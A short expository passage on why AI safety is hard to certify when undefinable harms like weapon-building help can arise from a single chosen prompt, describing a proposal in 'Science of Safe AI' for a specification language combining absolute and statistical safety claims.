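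Safety is hardest to certify when one chosen input could cause serious harm that nobody can define formally, such as useful help with building a weapon. Without a formal definition there is nothing to prove, and a failure rate doesn't measure how likely someone is to succeed by searching for the right prompt. *Science of Safe AI* asks how researchers could design a language for safety requirements that combines absolute and statistical definitions. One certificate could then include both kinds of claim, but someone would still have to define the harm.
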